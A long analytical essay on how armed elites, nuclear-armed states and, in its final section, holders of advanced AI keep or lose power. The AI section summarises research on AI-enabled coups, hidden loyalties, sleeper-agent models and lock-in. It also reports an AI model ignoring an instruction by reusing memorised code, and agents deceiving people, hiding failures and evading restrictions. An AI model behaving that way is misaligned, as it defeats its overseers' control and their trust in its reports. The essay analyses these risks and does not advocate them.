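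The match is close but weak evidence. India had a separate civil service, and the Colonial Service kept growing after India left the empire. The equation also includes a burden that grows forever, which makes every empire shrink eventually, so a good fit cannot show that administration was the cause. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden losses from their data as implausible, including Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil did declare independence in 1822, and empires can break apart abruptly, as British India did.

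Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long individual monarchs ruled in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings then began to outlast Muslim sultans. The researchers attribute this to how rulers raised armies. European kings needed soldiers from landowning nobles, who could demand limits on royal power in return, while sultans could buy mamluks and had less reason to bargain. Nobles with secure rights had less to gain from removing a king. Clearer rules of succession probably helped too. The Mamluk sultanate fits the pattern because its rulers were very insecure, but the sultanate itself outlasted many kingdoms.

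### Kemp's "Goliath's Curse"

Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) uses the name "Goliath" for a hierarchy in which an elite dominates everyone else. Kemp argues that Goliaths grew where rulers could seize and store food such as grain, where a few people could monopolise the best weapons, and where farmers could not easily move away. Bronze swords were easier to monopolise than wooden spears because they required scarce metal and skilled smiths. In Kemp's account, domination also produces inequality and rivalry, which make the society fragile. He estimates that the largest empires lasted 155 years on average.

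The four cases support his points about food and land better than his point about weapons. Messenian, Egyptian, Japanese and Indian rulers all lived off farmers who had few places to go. The mamluks and the British monopolised important weapons, but any Greek smith could make a spear, and Japan's rulers were better at controlling how peasants used guns than whether they owned them. The average of 155 years does not show that monopolising weapons shortens an empire's life, because that would require a comparison with similar societies that had no such monopoly.

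Reviewers have been respectful of Kemp's book but not fully convinced. The Irish Times' *Goliath's Curse* (2025) calls it powerful if uneven. In Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), the retired professor Stephen Harold Riggins praises the history but thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm of inequality and says too little about culture. He also doubts that past collapses are a guide to the future, and finds the book less relevant to readers who fear nuclear annihilation.

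That last criticism matters most here. Kemp argues that the more oppressive a society is, the more its people gain when it falls, and the Messenians would surely have agreed. But they could gain only because they survived, and Kemp warns that a modern global collapse, unlike past ones, might be permanent.

### The cases people forget

Regimes that last for centuries leave more monuments and records than those that fail quickly, so they are more likely to end up in a comparison like this one. The First Emperor unified China in 221 BC, confiscated weapons across the country and melted them down to make bells and twelve huge statues. In 209 BC conscripts rebelled, armed, according to later Chinese writers, with little more than sticks and farm tools, and the dynasty fell within three years. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, roughly half a million enslaved people began a revolt in 1791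 against a white population of 30,000 to 40,000, and the former slaves founded independent Haiti in 1804. Quarrels among the colony's free people and weapons from Spain helped them, but their success shows that an uprising from below can destroy an armed elite.

No premodern elite could have ended civilisation, and the losers in the four cases often kept a home or a position. Sparta kept its city, many mamluks served the Ottomans, samurai ran Japan's new government and the British went home. An elite that expected to lose everything might use a weapon that could kill everyone. If an arrangement has a 0.35 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 29 per cent chance of ending within a century. If one ending in five led to catastrophic use, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 7 in 10,000, which would use up all of Sotos's thousand-year limit.

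## What does the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states show?

Since 1945 a few states have had nuclear weapons and most have had none. This is the only mixed society that has lasted for decades with a weapon this destructive, though its members are governments rather than people. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The nine were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Russia and the United States together had about 83 per cent of the usable warheads.

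### The bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, turned this division into law. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and the fixed date prevents any other state from qualifying later. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

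Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear states promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them, and the other members promise not to make or accept them. In return, the other members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, which the countries that have it promise to share. All members also promise to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for this, and no inspector checks whether the five are keeping their promise.

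Non-nuclear states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors check these declarations using measurements, seals and cameras. The agency assumes that 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, may be enough for a bomb. At first inspectors looked mainly at what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency now offers a stricter agreement that lets it look for undeclared work, but states can refuse to sign it.

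If the agency's board finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council's five permanent members are the same five nuclear-weapon states, and each can veto a punishment. Each can also block any amendment to the treaty. A country may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The exchange suffers from a commitment problem. States without nuclear weapons give up something that inspectors can verify now, while the holders promise to disarm at some unspecified time. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the majority could have threatened to let it lapse, but at a 1995 conference they agreed to extend it forever. *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (The Astana Times, 2026) reports that the same conference backed creating a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction,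 which still does not exist. The holders have partly kept their word by reducing the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, but none of the five has given up the bomb.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes this without the condition "unless we are successful", which the Medford Mail Tribune (1963) printed at the time. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to control the bomb failed, so the smaller number of nuclear powers today could mean that he was wrong or that the efforts worked.

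In 1970 there were six nuclear powers, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. By 1975 India had also tested a device. The total was higher than Orwell's two or three superstates but far lower than Kennedy's 20 powers.

Like Kennedy, American forecasters usually overestimated how far and how fast the bomb would spread. Yusuf (2009) reviewed six decades of their predictions in *Predicting Proliferation* and found that they did so partly because they looked at which countries could build a bomb instead of which wanted to. Their lists had included every country that did build one, but they often got the dates wrong. In August 1949, the CIA sent out a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one five days later.

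| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Holders that the treaty recognises | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China |
| Never joined, and have nuclear weapons | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | North Korea |
| Built bombs and dismantled them | South Africa |
| Gave up weapons left on their territory by the Soviet Union | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
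| Worked towards a bomb, or seriously considered one, and stopped | Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and others |

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Kazakhstan had the fourth-largest arsenal in the world after the Soviet collapse, but Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Kazakhstan gave up less than the size of the arsenal suggests.

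### Why do most states abstain?

CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* attributes the small number of nuclear states to three barriers: treaties and norms, American promises to defend allies, and penalties for states caught trying to build a bomb. Cost is another possible reason. Each explains some cases well and others badly.

About 32 states without nuclear weapons are protected by an American guarantee, including 29 members of NATO as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. They make up only 17 per cent of the roughly 185 treaty members that have no bomb, so guarantees cannot explain why most of those members abstain. But they include many of the countries that could build one quickly. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and dropped it after Washington threatened to reconsider the alliance. In *Will we see more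 nuclear proliferation?*, published in The Jordan Times, the political scientist Joseph Nye calls the future of American alliances the key question. France was in NATO but built a bomb anyway, because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris.

Coercion has a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. Syria seems not to have tried again after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. Sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that such failures are misleading, because states that depend on American trade and aid give up early or never start, which leaves mostly the states that sanctions hurt least.

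Cost may deter some poor countries, but North Korea is very poor and has about 60 warheads, while many rich countries have none. One of them, Japan, keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium within its borders, enough for about 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

The effect of norms is the hardest to isolate, because governments tend to describe their actions as principled whatever their motives. South Africa's white government was preparing to give up power when it dismantled six bombs as the Cold War was ending, so it had several motives besides principle. The treaty also lets states see what their rivals are doing. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, so each could forgo weapons without fearing that the other was secretly ahead. Inspection works well for countries like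 these, which want a bomb only if their neighbour has one.

Most states have probably never wanted a nuclear weapon, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty can have made a difference only to the few dozen that might have built one. Alliances and threats also helped restrain those states.

### Would more holders be safer?

Kenneth Waltz thought the fear of nuclear weapons spreading further was exaggerated. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that countries start wars because they expect to win without suffering unbearable losses, and that nuclear weapons make this expectation absurd. He argued that a state needs only a few bombs that might survive an attack to deter a much stronger enemy. He thought rulers of new nuclear states would want to stay in power as much as anyone else, and he preferred slow spread to rapid spread or none.

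In a 1995 book written with Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan replied that Waltz had left out the organisations that handle the weapons. Officers follow routines, compete with other services and hide their mistakes. They may favour attacking a rival before it can build a bomb, and may neglect to protect their own weapons from a first strike.

Sagan's best evidence came from the United States. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

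Waltz is right only if each nuclear state becomes less dangerous as the number of them rises. If 18 states had the bomb instead of nine, each would have to be half as likely to use it just to keep the total risk the same. The requirement is stricter if the danger comes from pairs of rivals. Nine states form 36 pairs and 18 form 153, so the average pair would have to be less than a quarter as dangerous. Many of the extra pairs would have no quarrel, but states that acquire the bomb tend to have long-standing enemies nearby.

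Both men could cite India and Pakistan as evidence. The two countries fought in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and again in May 2025. SIPRI says that in 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. They were careful, as Waltz would predict, but their nuclear weapons did not prevent the war or the attacks on those bases.

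Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That record makes a yearly risk of 5 or 10 per cent unlikely, but with a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those 81 years would still have been about 44 per cent. The record therefore cannot show that the risk is close to the 7 in 10,000 a year that Sotos's thousand-year median requires.

Waltz makes a good case that governments rarely choose nuclear war. But he has no good answer to Sagan's argument about accidents, because even a sensible ruler cannot prevent a mistake they do not know about.

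### Iran and the failures of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The fighting lasted 12 days. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

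The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the first attacks. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site, but Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also left the agency unable to account for the uranium Iran already had.

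On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China among those against. By October, Iran's parliament had ten proposals to leave the treaty, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. In November a senior lawmaker said that parliament could quickly pass a law to leave once the country's leaders decided to. Iran's foreign ministry said that the leaders had not decided to leave and that Iran was meeting its obligations as long as it remained a member, as Vesti Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reports.

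Governments elsewhere can compare this with what happened to North Korea and Ukraine. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Most states have abstained for decades without suffering for it, and Iran got into trouble partly by coming so close to a bomb, so the comparison doesn't show that abstaining is generally foolish. It is most worrying for a state that already has a powerful enemy.

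The nuclear states have also been loosening the limits on themselves. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range forces at 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). The treaty had also required the two countries to exchange figures on their forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, now have to estimate numbers they used to get from official declarations. They estimate that China has about 620 warheads and expect its arsenal to keep growing.

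Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The 2015 conference failed because of disagreement over the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities.

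The final document would have required little of the five nuclear-weapon states even if the conference had agreed on it. An early draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this among the passages missing from the final draft, along with wording about the urgency of disarmament. Chatham House says the five states themselves forced the removal of language calling on them to begin negotiations.

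### A treaty can lose respect and still work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has clearly lost legitimacy, but its influence on states' behaviour looks much stronger. Its legal obligations are still in force, no state has acquired its first nuclear weapon since 2006, and North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. Chatham House is highly critical of the conference but still calls the treaty's record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons impressive.

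Few governments abstain from nuclear weapons mainly out of respect for the five recognized nuclear states, so a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference can fail without more states seeking weapons. A country with an American guarantee, or no serious enemy, has much the same reasons to abstain after a failed conference as before it. Failed conferences are therefore a poor warning of trouble. A better sign might be allies looking for new protectors. In 2025, several European states, including Germany, wanted to add nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to those they have with the United States. These allies are seeking protection rather than their own weapons, so this does not yet increase the number of nuclear states.

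Whether states forgo nuclear weapons depends on what their neighbours do. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran developed a bomb. This restraint can collapse suddenly, like a hated government that people obey only because others do.

### What the bomb did inside the states that have it

The nuclear states are themselves mixed societies, since very few of their citizens have any say over the use of the weapons. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this concentration of control is incompatible with democracy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A conventional war also needs many soldiers, who can refuse to fight, and Scarry interprets the constitutional right to bear arms as a way of spreading that power across the population. A president can order a nuclear attack without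 a vote in Congress or an army of willing soldiers.

She is more convincing about the soldiers than about Congress. The United States last formally declared war in 1942, and presidents have since fought large conventional wars without a declaration. But those wars needed soldiers, and resistance to the draft helped turn Americans against the war in Vietnam. Nobody could organise that kind of resistance in the half-hour it takes a missile to fly from Russia to the United States.

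The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), also sees a kind of despotism in the control of nuclear weapons. He puts more weight on speed, since there is no time to consult a legislature if missiles may arrive within minutes. He would therefore use arms control to allow more time for decisions and reduce the need for one person to make them.

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Langdon Winner asked whether some technologies require a particular kind of politics. He thought most leave people a good deal of choice. The atomic bomb was his clearest exception, because he thought something that lethal needs a strict chain of command, whatever the country's constitution. He saw it as a separate question whether this style of command would spread to the rest of society, and thought democracies had to work to prevent it.

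The nuclear states' practices suggest that Winner was right about strict control, but that the bomb does not require a single person to decide on its use. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without consulting him if an attack made consultation impossible. Pakistan formally gives the decision to a committee. China has long stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, which leaves time for discussion, though Kristensen and Korda think it may now keep a few ready to use. The need for a single decision-maker comes mainly from keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, as Deudney's argument implies. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

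Nuclear weapons have not turned democracies into dictatorships. Britain, France, India and the United States still hold elections that governments can lose. But they let very few people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they depend on those people being well informed. Matt Korda, quoted by SIPRI, warns that as some nuclear-armed states become more authoritarian, nobody can assume that their leaders will get accurate information in a crisis.

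In the 1970s people also worried about civilian nuclear power. Many governments planned reactors that would run on plutonium, so they would have to produce and transport it by the tonne. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and could measure it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, without anyone being able to prove it from the accounts. Guards would then have to watch people as well as material. Russell Ayres warned in a Harvard law journal in 1975 that this would lead to background checks, informers and wiretaps, and to sweeping searches if any plutonium disappeared.

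A case in West Germany soon seemed to confirm the warning. The domestic intelligence service suspected Klaus Traube, a manager at the company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor, of links with terrorists. In 1976, after he had lost his job, its agents broke into his house and planted a microphone. The suspicion was unfounded, and the bugging became a national scandal when *Der Spiegel* revealed it the following year.

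The fear that guarding plutonium would destroy civil liberties was never fully tested, because most countries dropped their plans to use plutonium. In 1977 the United States stopped supporting the commercial recovery of plutonium from used fuel, mainly to discourage other countries from making bombs with it. France went ahead on a large scale and remained a democracy, so guarding plutonium does not have to destroy civil liberties in general. But France's plutonium is concentrated at a few sites, where guards can watch the staff without watching the whole population. That would not be true of a weapon that people could make at home.

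### From states to persons

Nine nuclear-armed states are easier to live with than nine randomly chosen individuals with nuclear weapons would be. Waltz's argument depends on the holders being easy to find and having a lot to lose, which is true of governments. It might also apply to a well-organised group with a homeland, but not to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

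The treaty's success rate would not be good enough for individuals either. One of its roughly 190 members has left and built a bomb. If the same share of eight billion people broke a promise not to build a weapon that could kill millions, there would be about 42 million violators.

Some lessons carry over to other dangerous technologies. People may be more willing to give up a weapon if they can check that their rivals have done the same, as Argentina and Brazil could. They may also accept an unequal rule for decades if someone protects them and they have little use for the weapon. If the holders promise to disarm later, they will probably take a long time to do it.

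The comparison with nuclear and non-nuclear states makes a society of individuals look more stable than it would be, because nuclear states do not govern the non-nuclear ones. Countries without the bomb have their own armies, police and courts. Some opponents without nuclear weapons have even outlasted nuclear powers in war: North Vietnam outlasted the United States, and Afghan guerrillas outlasted the Soviet Union. Inside a single state, however, the people who control the dangerous technology may also command the police.

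## What does AI change?

Every armed elite so far has relied on people, such as police officers, who can refuse an order or join a crowd. Artificial intelligence could end that reliance by doing the work of soldiers, officials and workers. It may also be a dangerous technology itself, because the most capable models can break into computer systems and help with biological research that could lead to medicines or weapons. In 2026, companies and governments began to restrict who may use such models.

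### A workforce that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and robots that can do a soldier's job. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to advanced AI capabilities.

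A ruler has to win and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, but developers could build loyalty into a machine. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how machines might come to serve a ruler in this way without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a government confronting a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which to obey if the two conflict. Some robots then carry out illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, with only minimal checks that his orders are lawful. Officials resign in protest, which would normally paralyse a government, but the AI systems take over their work.

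Such a workforce would weaken all four conditions that encourage people to accept the holders' rule. The holders would no longer need the people's labour, so they would have less reason to share prosperity or let outsiders into the elite. They could also manage without legitimacy, since machines do not have to be convinced of their right to rule. A ruler with robot guards would not depend on their opinion the way Hume's sultan depended on that of his mamluks.

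Robot soldiers would also make a revolt less likely to succeed. Strikes would give workers much less bargaining power. If machines could make up nine-tenths of the output lost in a strike, workers who could have demanded up to 40 per cent of output could demand only 4 per cent. Rulers would face the guardianship dilemma with whoever controls the machines' software instead of with generals.

Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that all this required AI far beyond what existed then. Office work is now much closer to automation than soldiering is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company's public model, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, compared with 17.9 per cent for the previous version. The score on a test of robot control rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent, but the robots were simulated.

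The cost of replacing soldiers with robots may not be an obstacle for long. By one rough estimate, a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and mass production could bring this below $1. A force of 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year at $18 an hour, and less than $900 million at under $1. If the robots could do the job, a ruler who once had to keep 100,000 soldiers content would need only the money and a few technicians.

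### Loyalties that nobody can see

Like a human spy, an AI system could also secretly serve someone other than the institution that uses it, but developers could derive a whole workforce from a few compromised systems. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced the employees who might have noticed and objected.

Hidden loyalties would undermine the checks that holders place on each other, including rival armed forces. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two forces has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that both join is 1 per cent. If both run on copies of the same compromised model, the chance is 10 per cent, and adding more forces that use it doesn't reduce that. The problem arises whenever rival forces use the same software.

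AI would also make mutual inspection harder. Inspectors in Argentina and Brazil can measure uranium, but nobody has an equally reliable way to test whom an AI system is loyal to. An AI company may also know far more about the technology than the officials who examine its products.

The evidence for this risk is thinner than for the first. Researchers have built demonstration models, known as "sleeper agents", that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. This work shows that a model can conceal a goal, but not that a conspirator could pass one down through several generations of AI and past an army's tests undetected.

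### The best systems for a few

Access to the most advanced AI could alone give a few people enough power for a coup. An executive or official could reserve the best systems for a small circle, perhaps for security reasons. According to Forethought, a leading project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human by 2030. Because copies need no sleep or holidays, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. These figures assume the AI uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain does.

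A small group would not have to defeat an entire army to seize power. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. With enough AI labour, the group might develop its own autonomous weapons without employing anyone who could warn the public, or it might hack into the robots the army already has.

Exclusive access to AI would upset the balance between the holders of dangerous technology. A few kind holders can protect the rest of society from the other holders only while their own weapons are about as good as the others'.

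| Risk factor | What it weakens | What could still restrain the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal workforce | Strikes, resignations and the soldiers' power to refuse | Other states, rival holders, or machines that disobey |
| Hidden loyalties | Divided forces and mutual inspection | Someone who discovers the loyalty in time |
| Exclusive access | The balance between holders | Rivals who catch up |

### Could such a regime become permanent?

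A ruler with a machine workforce would avoid many of the problems that ended earlier regimes. For example, Sparta ran short of citizens, and a mamluk governor changed sides during a battle. The ruler could copy a reliable machine as often as he liked, and the copies would not age or defect. They might even keep pursuing his goals after his death. Forethought therefore thinks that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, which would be the most extreme form of lock-in.

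To last indefinitely, a regime would need an extremely low risk of ending in any year. If AI removed nine-tenths of the risk that premodern states faced, their median lifespan would rise from about 200 years to about 2,000. For anyone living under such a regime, this would be as bad as permanence, but the regime would still end one day. It would be permanent only if AI also removed the causes of the remaining tenth of the risk.

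Foreign powers are probably the hardest cause to remove. They contributed to the end of all four of the long-lived armed elites, and Russell thought that a scientific dictatorship would not last unless it was worldwide. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that very rapid progress in AI could give one country (the United States now, or possibly China later) such an advantage that whoever seized power there could in effect control the rest of the world.

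The argument for lock-in depends heavily on the ruler having no serious rival. While a rival exists, the ruler has to keep improving his machines rather than copying them exactly. With each new generation, the machines' goals may change, or someone may insert a different loyalty. A ruler without rivals could stop improving his machines and only copy them.

### Disobedience, rivalry and diffusion

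A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines also has to trust the machines. In a test, the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, not to reproduce computer code from memory. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* mentions at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It adds that these agents, unlike some at American companies, had not escaped their operators' control.

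A plotter who knew his AI systems would disobey him might give up on a coup, but Forethought points out that only obvious disobedience would deter him. If the systems merely appeared loyal, he might take power with their help and then lose it to them, and the people they ruled would be no better off than if he had kept it.

Rivalry between states makes a permanent world regime less likely but may make a coup within one state more likely. Governments that fear falling behind have a reason to deploy military AI before testing it properly, and such haste produced the robots with unclear instructions in the scenario above.

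The most practical reason to doubt that a monopoly would last is diffusion, the spread of the technology to other people and countries. But anyone who obtains a copy of a model still needs data centres to run it at a leading company's scale. How much a lead matters also depends on the speed of progress. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer four months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower could. If AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, a developer with the same lead could handle tasks 16 times as long.

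### Who received the restricted models?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the main organisations given access: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic chose these organisations, and offered up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair software weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

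Anthropic's reason was a sudden improvement in Mythos Preview's ability to attack software. Anthropic reported that its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a repeat of the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to combine separate steps into a complete attack.

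On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If each of the roughly 200 organisations independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting someone misuse the model, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be about 87 per cent. However, the partners use the model through online services and do not have their own copies, so Anthropic can cut off a careless partner.

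By 12 June Anthropic had also released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, so the few vetted users have a less restricted version of a model anyone can buy.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order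 as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

On 26 June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, introduced GPT-5.6 under a government restriction. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 government-approved companies could use it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and "shared" the participants' names with officials, but does not say that officials approved them. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made many changes after discussions with the administration.

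OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first recipients. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the company limits access to guard against misuse and chooses institutions that do legitimate and beneficial research. OpenAI later let more organisations apply.

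| Model | Who could use it | Who decided | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and its successors | About 50 organisations, then about 200 or more | Anthropic | Since April, and still in force in November |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved research organisations | OpenAI | Still in force, with wider access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody at first, then some American organisations | US Commerce Department | 19 days for Fable 5 |
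| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | US government and OpenAI | 13 days |

Not all of these models clearly count as dangerous technologies. Nobody has used one to kill on a mass scale, and an attack that affects 100 million people might only leave most of them without electricity for a day. Biological models come closer to the definition, because a pathogen can kill people directly.

### How soon did others catch up?

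OpenAI says that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's software into attacks, while needing only about a third as much output. OpenAI reported this 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the public could buy GPT-5.6, with safeguards, 13 days later. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first had one in less than four weeks.

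Open-weight models spread the capability further. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic, though CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dates the release to 16 June. Sivesind also reports that GLM-5.2 found software weaknesses about as well as Mythos. But finding a weakness is easier than exploiting it, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

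AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warns that its tests cannot show whether open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview, which made an unusually large jump. The tests also cover only hacking, so they do not indicate how soon a rival might match GPT-Rosalind.

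In July two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be a harder target.

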